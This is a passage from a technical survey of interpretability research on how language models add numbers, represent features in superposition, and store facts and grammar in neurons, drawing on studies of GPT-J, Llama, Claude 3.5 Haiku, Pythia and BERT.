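| 5 | 72 | 72 | 288 | 360, i.e. 0 | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 216 | 324 | 540, i.e. 180 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 129.6 | 212.4 | 342 | 95 |

The method doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. On the circle for the last digit, 6 plus 9 goes past a full turn and stops at 5, while the circle with period 100 uses the full numbers, not just their last digits. The linear term can distinguish numbers that share a position on that circle, such as 95 and 195.

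The shorter periods add precision. On the circle with a period of 100, 95 is only 3.6 degrees from 94 and 96, so a tiny error gives the wrong answer. With a period of 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart. The linear term is too imprecise for addition on its own. In a preliminary test, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and added positions along it. Although the fit was nearly perfect ($R^2=0.997$), this gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

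Suppose, as a simplification, that the last stage adds up one cosine per period with equal weights. The right answer, 95, then scores 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score about 1.1, but 85 and 105 score 3.8, because they match 95 on the three short periods and are only 36 degrees away on the circle for the long one.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low weren't significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the errors arise in the final stage, where the scores have a strong period of 10 and tend to be higher for smaller numbers. Longer sums may fail differently. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues that traces off-by-one errors in additions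 of up to ten digits to noise in an internal carry signal.

### What the components of GPT-J do

The evidence for the four stages comes from analyzing attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads has 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the two separate numbers, five pass on the finished sum, and four do some of both. The MLP blocks matter more, and 11 of the 28 account for 95% of their joint effect. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, by contrast, attention was responsible for the remainders, so even models that use the same waves may use attention and MLPs differently.

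Kantamneni and Tegmark then used attribution to find the 4,587 most influential neurons, about 1% of the total. When they fixed all the others at their average activation, GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts. This supports claim 3, about the small share of neurons, whether or not those neurons implement heuristics.

They described each neuron's input, before the function $g$ acts on it, as a mixture of straight lines and waves:

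$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\Big[c_t\,t+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}c_{T,t}\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\Big].$$

Replacing the real inputs with these fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance that the 1% of neurons achieve. The formula is flexible, with 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, but it has to describe each neuron's response to 10,000 sums. The fits also change with depth in the way the four stages require. In layers 14 to 18 the waves mostly depend on $a$ and $b$ separately, and from layer 19 on they mostly depend on $a+b$. These later neurons tend to raise and lower the scores of answers with the same period that dominates their input.

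We do not yet know how layers 14 to 18 turn the two separate helices into the helix of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the network uses the trigonometric identities above, but they could not isolate that computation. They nevertheless take the helix for $a+b$, which they found in all three models, as compelling evidence of the Clock algorithm. This seems too strong, because the helix shows the form in which the model stores 95, but not how the model computed it. The Pizza algorithm also ends with an angle for the sum, and a large set of rules for pairs of digits could produce a result in the same form. The study of heuristic neurons leaves the same step unexplained.

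The most detailed evidence for rotation also comes from a different model (GPT-J) than the most detailed evidence for heuristics (Llama3-8B). The helix for the sum has a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think it likely that Llama uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLP neurons contain an extra multiplication. They also note that the Llama neurons found by Nikankin and colleagues look unlike those in GPT-J.

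### Months without a twelve-month clock

Feucht and colleagues looked for rotation in Llama-3.1-8B using questions that seem suited to it, such as which month comes six months after August. Their patches between sums and month questions showed that the model computes an ordinary sum first. Earlier work had shown that the model arranges the months in a circle, so it could instead have found the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

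The model's errors are also evidence against a twelve-month clock. It answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the answer lay past December. On a circle, crossing December should be no harder than any other step. Probes found the circle at the token for the starting month, but at the last token it appeared only around layers 22 to 25, too late to produce the result, which had already emerged there in layer 18.

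To find the layer that does the addition, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train subspaces for the two inputs and the result. For example, if the starting-month subspace is patched from a question about October into "two months after April", the model should answer December. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, eight dimensions were enough to swap the starting month in 93.4% of test cases and the number of months in 97.5%. Just after that block, success with the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the resulting month worked in 85.2% of cases.

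This suggests that the block combines the two inputs. The picture is less clean for plain sums, where the search could swap either number in only 62% to 64% of cases before the block, although it could swap the result in 96.6% after it. (A subspace that someone has trained to produce an effect is also weaker evidence than one found independently.)

In a second experiment, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of the answer for every period up to 150. The probes were reliable for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100. Using the same probes, they found circles with base-10 periods in the questions about months, weekdays and hours, so the model seems to use one number system for all of them.

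The researchers then changed the angles. "Four months after March" gives the sum 7, and setting the angles to those of 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average this worked in all the tasks, although the probes had been trained only on sums. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times their normal size, and the change had little effect on some prompts, such as "three months after January". The angles clearly influence the answer, but something else in the model seems to preserve the original one.

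The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 fall into groups by period. Each neuron's activation varies periodically with the sum, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. On the circle for remainders modulo 5, for instance, each of six neurons contributes an arrow in a fixed direction, scaled by its activation. The arrows add up to one that points roughly to the right remainder, so no single neuron needs to represent a remainder.

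These neurons also offer a clue about the missing step in GPT-J. A neuron in Llama computes two signals from the state and multiplies them. On questions about hours, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one signal depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. In neuron 8887, the first is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. The identity for $\cos(w(a+b))$ requires products of periodic signals like these. However, on plain sums, both signals depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the clue is weakest for the task in dispute.

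### Whether rotation and heuristics conflict

The two accounts can describe the same neuron. Suppose the state contains a helix for the answer $s$, and a neuron's input weights pick out the circle with period 10. Its input is then proportional to

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-d)}{10}$$

for some number $d$. If $d$ is 8, the neuron responds most strongly to answers ending in 8. The labelling procedure of Nikankin and colleagues considers only as many of the strongest prompts as fit the rule, so it would label this neuron "ends in 8", even though the neuron also responds to 7 and 9. A neuron that reads the circle with period 2 would look like a rule for even or odd answers. One that reads the linear term would respond above or below some value, and so would look like a range heuristic.

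A person inspecting the neurons of a model that adds by rotation should therefore expect to see something like range and remainder heuristics. In the last step of both the Clock algorithm and a bag of heuristics, each answer's score is the sum of many separate contributions, none of which identifies the answer on its own.

Other heuristics don't fit the helix. It has no period that matches the multiplication neuron for multiples of 13, and a division neuron that responds to 1, 2, 7 and 8 doesn't follow a simple wave. The helix also explains less of GPT-J's behaviour on multiplication and division. Models may well add with something like rotation and rely more on separate rules to multiply and divide.

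The two accounts differ on whether the rules are independent, so they make different predictions. In a strict bag of heuristics, each neuron computes its own condition from the two numbers. If the model adds by rotation, it computes one representation of the sum, and all the neurons read from it.

If the neurons share a representation, changing it should shift them all to the same new answer. A strict bag of heuristics has no shared representation to change. The Llama angle experiment favours a shared representation, but other mechanisms remain possible because the intervention used tenfold strength and still failed to change the answer on some prompts.

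Rotation in base 10 also restricts the remainders a model can use. A bag of heuristics could just as well contain rules about remainders modulo 3 or 7, which would also help narrow down an answer. On plain sums in Llama, the probes reliably found only periods that divide 100, as the rotation account predicts. Under that account, a neuron that depends only on the circle with period 100 should respond at intervals of 100. Neuron 12439, which responds to differences from 150 to 180, would then also respond to differences from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. It responds to only one range, so it must use other information too, which could be the linear term or a rule of its own.

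A list with a separate neuron for each pair of remainders modulo 5 would need 25 neurons. Llama seems to use only six in layer 18, because each contributes to many pairs. This is evidence against one neuron per rule, at least on the questions about hours, where the researchers observed the arrows.

Errors of 10, by contrast, fit both accounts. A range rule combined with a last-digit rule also leaves candidates 10 apart, such as 158, 168 and 178 in the earlier example.

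A better test would be to remove all the neurons labelled "ends in 8" and look at sums ending in 3, the digit opposite 8 on a circle of ten digits. If the neurons carry a wave, their activation on these sums can be negative, which would lower the score of 8 and raise that of 3. Removing them should then reduce accuracy on these sums too. Detectors that respond only to a final 8 would be inactive, so removing them should make no difference. When Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons by label, accuracy also fell somewhat on addition prompts that didn't match the label. But they report a single average for all such prompts, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy fell on sums ending in the opposite digit.

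## Neurons or learned features: grammar, city-to-capital questions and addition

The six Llama neurons together indicate a remainder modulo 5, but none of them does so on its own, so describing them one at a time may miss what they do jointly. Many interpretability researchers instead analyze units that a second network learns from the model's activations. If circuits made of these units were much smaller than circuits made of neurons, that would be evidence against claim 2 (one neuron per rule) and claim 3 (few neurons per task).

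### Three features in two neurons

The case against neurons begins with a shortage. Text has far more properties worth representing than a model has neurons. Superposition gets around this by giving each feature a combination of neurons instead of a neuron of its own. As an invented example, take a layer with two neurons that has to recognise three phrases:

| Phrase just read | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
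|---|---|---|
| "prime factors" | 1 | 0 |
| "social security" | 0 | 1 |
| "ice cream" | 1 | 1 |

A later layer can recover all three phrases from the two activations $n_1$ and $n_2$:

$$\text{prime factors}=\max(0,\,n_1-n_2),$$
$$\text{social security}=\max(0,\,n_2-n_1),$$
$$\text{ice cream}=\max(0,\,n_1+n_2-1).$$

For "ice cream" the formulas correctly give 0, 0 and 1. But neuron 1 responds to both number theory and dessert, and ablating it on "ice cream" would make the network identify the phrase as "social security".

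The scheme fails when two features occur together. If "prime factors" and "social security" were both present, both neurons would be active and the later layer would treat this as "ice cream". This can't happen with phrases, because only one of them can end at a given word, but it would often happen with features like "this text is French" and "this text is about law". Superposition should therefore be most common among features that rarely or never occur together.

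Even in this example each phrase involves only two neurons, so superposition contradicts claim 2 but not claim 3.

### Phrases and languages in Pythia

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for both kinds of representation in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features with sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most $k$ neurons. If a probe with $k=1$ detects a feature well, the neuron it uses is a good candidate for representing that feature.

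To study phrases, the researchers chose 21 compounds whose meaning differs from that of their separate words, such as "social security". Many single neurons responded to a compound and hardly at all to its two words in other combinations. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so they did not each represent a single feature. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The usual method of looking at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly would have been misleading for this neuron, because 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

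The model can still identify the phrase by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to other word combinations, but these differ between the neurons, so the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed.

They expected features that describe a whole passage to be different, since these features matter for many predictions and often coincide with others. The probes found neurons that seem to respond only to French, or only to one programming language. A neuron in the one-billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting the matching kind of text but barely affected its predictions on other text. Zeroing one neuron raised the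 loss on French passages by an average of 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, perhaps because the largest model's other half a million neurons include more that do similar work.

Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is hard to prove a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and it is unclear whether that counts as a second meaning. Tests can also miss rare meanings. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1-score above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of what activated it. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among ordinary words that they barely affected the score.

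The opposite mistake is also possible. If a probe needs three neurons to detect a feature, the feature may be in superposition, or it may just combine three cleaner ones. For example, a model could recognise a living female football player with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, which would be consistent with claim 2.

Superposition also seems to depend on depth. Toy models predict that neurons in superposition have large input weights and large negative biases (constants that keep a neuron inactive until its input is strong). In the Pythia models, this pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the layers. This is somewhat reassuring for the arithmetic studies, because their labelled result neurons are in the later half of the network. But the Pythia finding may not carry over to Llama's sums, which are very different features from Pythia's phrases.

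### Replacing neurons with learned features

If a model stores three features in two neurons, a researcher could try to recover the three. A learned feature dictionary is a second network that does this. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder, which takes an activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a longer list of feature activations

$$f=g(W(x-b)+c),$$

where $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned. It then reconstructs $x$ as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few features active at once. A transcoder works similarly but predicts the output of an MLP block from its input, so it can stand in for the block.

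Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a replacement of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoder has 30 million features across all layers. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output. They then removed the weak connections and grouped the remaining features by hand according to the texts that activate them. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and they tested it by changing the corresponding activations in that model.

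For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths. On one, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds another for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which in turn feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits: a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths meet at the end, where 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. (When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, but the graph for that conversation contained the same two paths.)

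These are a range rule and a last-digit rule much like those that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama. They couldn't determine where the last digit of the answer comes from, but in Haiku it seems to come from a memorised table of one-digit sums. So the graph supports claim 1 for the step from operands to answer, but not claim 2, since each rule belongs to a learned feature that may involve many neurons.

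The 6-plus-9 feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature in this citation, the predicted year changed. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Most of the effect passed through the features for the sum, as expected from the graph.

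This is broader evidence of reuse than three formats of the same problem provide. However, the table of digit sums may partly reflect the method. If the model stores last digits on a circle, as the helix account proposes, describing a digit takes two coordinates, usually both nonzero. A dictionary with a separate feature for each of the ten digits needs only one active feature. Training the dictionary to keep few features active would therefore favour ten separate features even if the model itself computed with angles.

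### From Dallas to Austin in Haiku

The second example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have stored a direct association between the two cities.

The graph shows both a two-step path and a direct one. In the two-step path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

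Lindsey and colleagues tested each group by inhibiting it, that is, by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they inhibited the group that promotes capitals, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

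The more convincing test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones while the model ran the original prompt, and it answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still mentioned Dallas, a direct association can't explain this answer. Replacements that weren't US states also worked in some cases but needed larger changes.

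The second step of a two-step chain depends on the first, and direct connections run alongside the chain, so the mechanism is neither a bag of independent rules nor a tidy algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they examined. On medical questions, part of the computation followed recognisable diagnostic steps, while many other heuristics, some clinically sounder than others, also contributed to the answer. On the capital question, some late features lowered the score of "Austin" at the point where it was the likely next word, much as the last layer of Othello-GPT lowers the scores of legal moves.

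### What the replacement model leaves out

The transcoder's features don't reproduce Haiku's activations exactly, so for each prompt Lindsey and colleagues add an error term equal to the difference. Error terms can influence the answer but can't be interpreted, which means a graph may leave part of the computation unexplained.

The replacement also doesn't explain attention. It copies from the original model which tokens each head attends to and treats this as given. That is harmless when heads only move information between tokens, but it leaves part of the computation unexplained when that computation includes selecting which tokens to attend to. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the features for "opposite" seem to influence the answer "large" partly by changing what some heads attend to, and the graph can't show this.

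The published examples are also successes. The researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then capture only a small part of what happens. The prompts that get published are those that break down into a handful of nameable rules, so for claim 1 the examples can show that such rules exist but not how much of the model's behaviour they account for.

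### Two hundred neurons for agreement

Given these costs, learned features need to offer a clear advantage over neurons. Arora and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing the size of the circuits that each gives for the same task. They used Llama 3.1 8B and an existing benchmark of subject–verb agreement with four kinds of sentence:

| Kind of sentence | Beginning | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
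| Simple | The parents | are |
| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

Each example has a partner in which the relevant noun switches between singular and plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each kind, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

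They compared several sets of units, including an MLP block's neuron activations $a_i$ and its output vector $\sum_i a_i v_i$, which are easy to confuse. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the output vector as the neurons and found them much worse than learned features.

Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the function $g$, which gives single neurons a special status that single output coordinates lack. One neuron's value vector generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates, so preserving even one neuron's contribution means keeping a large part of the output vector.

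### Attribution in a single pass

Using activations narrowed the gap, but neuron circuits found with integrated gradients, the averaging method described earlier, were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues therefore switched to another attribution method, RelP, which they developed at the same time as another group.

RelP keeps the basic attribution formula but computes the derivative differently, to reduce the errors that arise where the network's response curves. Llama's MLP blocks, for example, use the function

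$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. At $x=-1.28$ this curve reaches its lowest point, about −0.28. The slope there is zero, so an ordinary derivative gives the input no credit for the output. RelP instead holds $\sigma(x)$ fixed at its current value of 0.22 and treats the function as multiplication by 0.22. Input times slope is then −1.28 × 0.22, which is the actual output.

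RelP also holds the attention patterns and the rescaling of the running state fixed. The extra multiplication in Llama's neurons would still cause double counting. If two signals of 3 and 4 are multiplied to give 12, then multiplying each signal by its derivative credits each with 12, or 24 in total. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 12. With these rules, the attributions in each layer sum to the output score, and RelP needs only one backward pass, while the researchers' version of integrated gradients needed ten.

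Like Haiku's replacement model, RelP holds attention fixed, so it ignores a neuron's influence on where later heads attend. Unlike the replacement model, RelP only ranks the neurons. The researchers tested the chosen circuits in the unmodified model, so if the ranking had missed important neurons, faithfulness would have been low.

Circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete. Keeping only those neurons preserved almost all of the difference between the two verbs, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. (The paper's summary gives about a hundred, which is an order-of-magnitude figure.) Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 450,000 MLP neurons at each token position, so this is a tiny share. Circuits of autoencoder features were no better. The result also held when the researchers selected neurons without using the partner sentences, which matters because most real text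 has no natural partner.

This is the best result so far for claim 3 outside arithmetic. It also shows that learned features don't give much smaller circuits than neurons on this benchmark. That weakens a common argument against claim 2, which is that neurons must be the wrong unit because their circuits are much larger.

### The same capitals, neuron by neuron

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, as one of 50 questions about state capitals. They kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely tokens, and excluded 12 that were active in every dataset. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another model had written.

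The 23 neurons fell into six groups that match those in Haiku: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test each group, the researchers multiplied all its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, produced the capitals of other states. Changing the state group did not alter the top answer.

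The researchers selected the 23 neurons by their descriptions and knew which groups to expect, which makes the agreement with Haiku less surprising. The other 234 neurons also had substantial attributions, and their roles remain unclear. The steering results don't depend on the labels in the same way, but the researchers steered only the chosen neurons and selected a strength for each group.

The most direct evidence for claim 2 comes from a single neuron in layer 23, number 8079, whose description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions. In most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron apparently helps the model get from a state to its capital for many different states, which is a more general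 role than storing a fact about Texas.

They also looked for the features of Haiku's addition graph, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit from 0 to 9, they found at least one neuron whose attribution clearly separates sums with that ending from the rest. The best neuron, for sums ending in 1, had a higher attribution on a sum ending in 1 than on a sum with a different ending in 99.9% of comparisons. Neurons for the tens digit were less precise and may only track the rough size of the sum.

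As a check, the researchers searched for neurons that track the remainder for each divisor from 2 to 9. They found one for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, but nothing comparable for 3, 7 or 9. Several last-digit neurons also cover two neighbouring digits. One in layer 19 is linked to sums ending in 0 or 1, and another to sums ending in 8 or 9. Both findings fit the wave account at least as well as the idea that each digit has its own detector.

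### How far the result reaches

Small circuits are easy to find on the agreement benchmark. Its sentences are short and follow fixed templates, so the subject always appears at the same token position. The measure compares two forms of one verb, so the circuit doesn't need to predict that a verb comes next or which verb fits. The ablations also alter only the units being compared, so the attention heads can still carry the subject's number to the end of the sentence.

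The count of 200 therefore applies to a template, not to English agreement as a whole. Other constructions may need other neurons, and nobody has counted how many agreement would take across ordinary text. For the capitals, the researchers traced a separate circuit for each question, so the whole set could use many neurons even if each circuit is small.

The comparison with learned features has limits too. For Llama, it used a single family of autoencoders, with eight times as many features as the vector has coordinates. Better autoencoders might have given smaller circuits. But the autoencoders' error terms could enter a circuit as separate units, an advantage that neurons don't have. Tests on Gemma 2, a Google model family, used different autoencoders and two model sizes. Activations again gave far smaller circuits than outputs and stayed competitive with learned features, and quadrupling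 the number of features made little difference.

A small set of neurons can also have complicated wiring. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions and pruned the connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections, or roughly 100 per neuron, to get faithfulness above 80%. If each neuron applied its own rule to the sentence independently, far fewer should be enough. Many of these connections may be weak, but needing so many is some evidence against the independence that a bag of heuristics requires. The researchers also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

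### Few neurons, several meanings

The agreement circuits also show that a neuron can matter greatly for a task without having a single meaning. Arora and colleagues examined the 500 most influential neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Some are easy to connect to grammar. For example, a neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages and matters at the subject and the word after it.

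Other neurons respond to a mix of things. In Llama, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs may have different triggers. Neuron 11158 in layer 30, which has the highest attribution just before the verb, becomes positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another neuron in the same layer becomes positive at the end of English phrases that join two names, such as "Chen and Sandino", and negative on plural forms in other languages. The automatic descriptions of some influential neurons don't mention grammatical number.

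The Dallas circuit has similar cases. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one in the "say Austin" group is about words ending in "un". The groups have clearer meanings than many of their neurons, as one would expect if the model represents a city by a combination of imprecise neurons.

This is consistent with the small circuits. The benchmark contains only short English sentences, so the Russian trigger of neuron 11158 never occurs and the neuron can act as a clean signal for a singular subject. Neuron 1 in the invented example would likewise perfectly detect "prime factors" in any test that left out ice cream. A narrow task, such as agreement or two-number arithmetic, makes claim 2 look better than it is but doesn't affect the support for claim 3 on that task.

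### Models with few connections

Another approach is to change the model so that its neurons are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights must be zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Such a network can generally learn less than a dense one of the same size. The example discussed here is a 12-layer model trained only on Python code, so it is much narrower than a general-purpose language model.

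In this model, Gao and colleagues analysed by hand how the network closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They found four important neurons in the first layer. One responds to both single and double quotation marks, one responds to them with opposite signs, and the other two help tell them apart. A few neurons with short descriptions can therefore explain the task, although even here one neuron does different things depending on its sign.

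In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) tested whether an automated system could find and describe such neurons. They wrote 100 prompts for each of 16 elements of Python, such as comments and import statements, and searched the first layer for neurons that respond to one element more than to the others. The search found candidates for all 16 elements and recovered two of the four neurons from the manual analysis. One of the two it missed responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so a search for differences between the kinds could not find it.

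For 14 of the candidates, a language model then proposed a description of the neuron and wrote new prompts that should or shouldn't activate it. The descriptions correctly predicted the neuron's response 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and 12 of the 14 did better than chance. The description for error-handling code was right every time, but the one for class definitions was right only 69% of the time. The listed accuracies are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each neuron was tested on 16 prompts. With so few prompts, guessing would score 69% or higher about one time in ten.

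Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take the results as a sign that neurons in weight-sparse models tend to have one meaning. But they didn't run the same test on the neurons of an ordinary transformer, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy comes from the sparse weights. A single description was also wrong in a quarter of cases on average, even though the network's design favours neurons that are easy to describe.

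## Neurons said to hold facts, hallucination and other behaviours

Arithmetic and verb agreement suit neuron-level analysis because every question has a right answer and researchers can generate as many similar questions as they need. But researchers have also credited small sets of neurons with less tidy behaviour, such as recalling a fact, making one up, or giving in to a user who is wrong. Such claims often merge three findings:

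1. The neurons predict the behaviour, i.e. their activations differ between cases where it occurs and cases where it doesn't.
2. The neurons can change the behaviour, i.e. it becomes more or less frequent when someone alters their activations.
3. The neurons implement the behaviour, i.e. the model ordinarily produces it through them.

A neuron that responds to obscure topics would predict wrong answers without causing them. If a neuron raises the score of "Paris", forcing it to a very high activation could make the model answer "Paris" to almost any question, even if the neuron is normally inactive on questions about geography. Support for the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis requires the third finding, because the hypothesis is about how the model normally works.

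### A handful of neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express individual facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They studied BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words. The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Their 27,738 facts cover 34 relations, such as "capital", and each relation has almost nine differently worded prompts on average.

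For each prompt they scored the neurons with integrated gradients. Let $\bar a_i$ be a neuron's normal activation and $P(a)$ the probability of the right answer when the neuron has activation $a$. The score is

$$\bar a_i\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\,\bar a_i)\,d\alpha \;=\; P(\bar a_i)-P(0).$$

By basic calculus, the right-hand side equals the fall in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that reached at least 20% of the top score on most of a fact's prompts. They adjusted the required share of prompts for each relation until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The reported average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore depends on that target as well as on the model.

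Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect (−1.5% and −1.3%). These percentages are relative, so a 29% drop would take a probability of 50% to about 35%. The result from zeroing is close to circular, since the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability, so the result from doubling is better evidence that these neurons control the answer.

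The neurons' activations also predict the facts fairly well. On web texts that mention both names in a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the second name hidden, the neurons for that fact had an average activation of 0.485, compared with 0.019 on texts selected only for mentioning the first name. Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of the neurons may therefore respond more to the relation, such as being a capital, than to the particular fact.

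Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. In the value vectors of about four neurons, they subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But random neurons are a weak comparison, because most of them are probably almost inactive on the prompt, and changing an inactive neuron's value vector has no effect. Editing any neurons that are strongly active on the prompt might have worked, whether or not they had anything to do with the old answer.

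### The same method applied to grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". If the method finds neurons for grammatical number as easily as for capitals, finding neurons for capitals doesn't show that a model has a special store of facts.

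In BERT, the search found two neurons. One, in layer 9, appeared for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. The other, in layer 10, appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that". Both are in the upper layers, as are the neurons for facts.

Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that weren't used to find it, such as "both" and "several", and raised that of most singular ones. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns but can go with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron's effect seems to depend on which words tend to occur together, not on the grammatical rule.

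Suppression overturned few of BERT's actual choices, at most 5.2%. Editing knowledge neurons isn't reliable for facts either. It succeeded for between 1.7% and 47.9% of facts, depending on the model and dataset, in results that Niu and colleagues take from Yao and colleagues.

Niu and colleagues also examined ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. ROME almost always changes the answer to the prompt used for the edit, but the change often doesn't carry over to other wordings. After an edit from "dentist" to "lawyer", GPT-2 XL output "lawyer" for a prompt about a toothache but still output "dentist" for one about "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

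Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". The model may have a general representation of toothache that ROME did not edit, so the failed edits don't show that it lacks one. The model could also store the pattern in many other neurons, even though the two neurons had only a small effect. The plural neuron is more informative for the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis because it fits the definition of a heuristic. But since 95% of BERT's choices were unchanged, it can be only a small part of how the model handles agreement.

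### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an edit works best where the model stores the fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. It looked at whole MLP layers rather than single neurons.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a kind of denoising. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, for instance "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations in five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. For each fact, they also used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers.

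The strength of a fact's tracing effect in a layer was almost unrelated to how well editing that layer rewrote the fact. In layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

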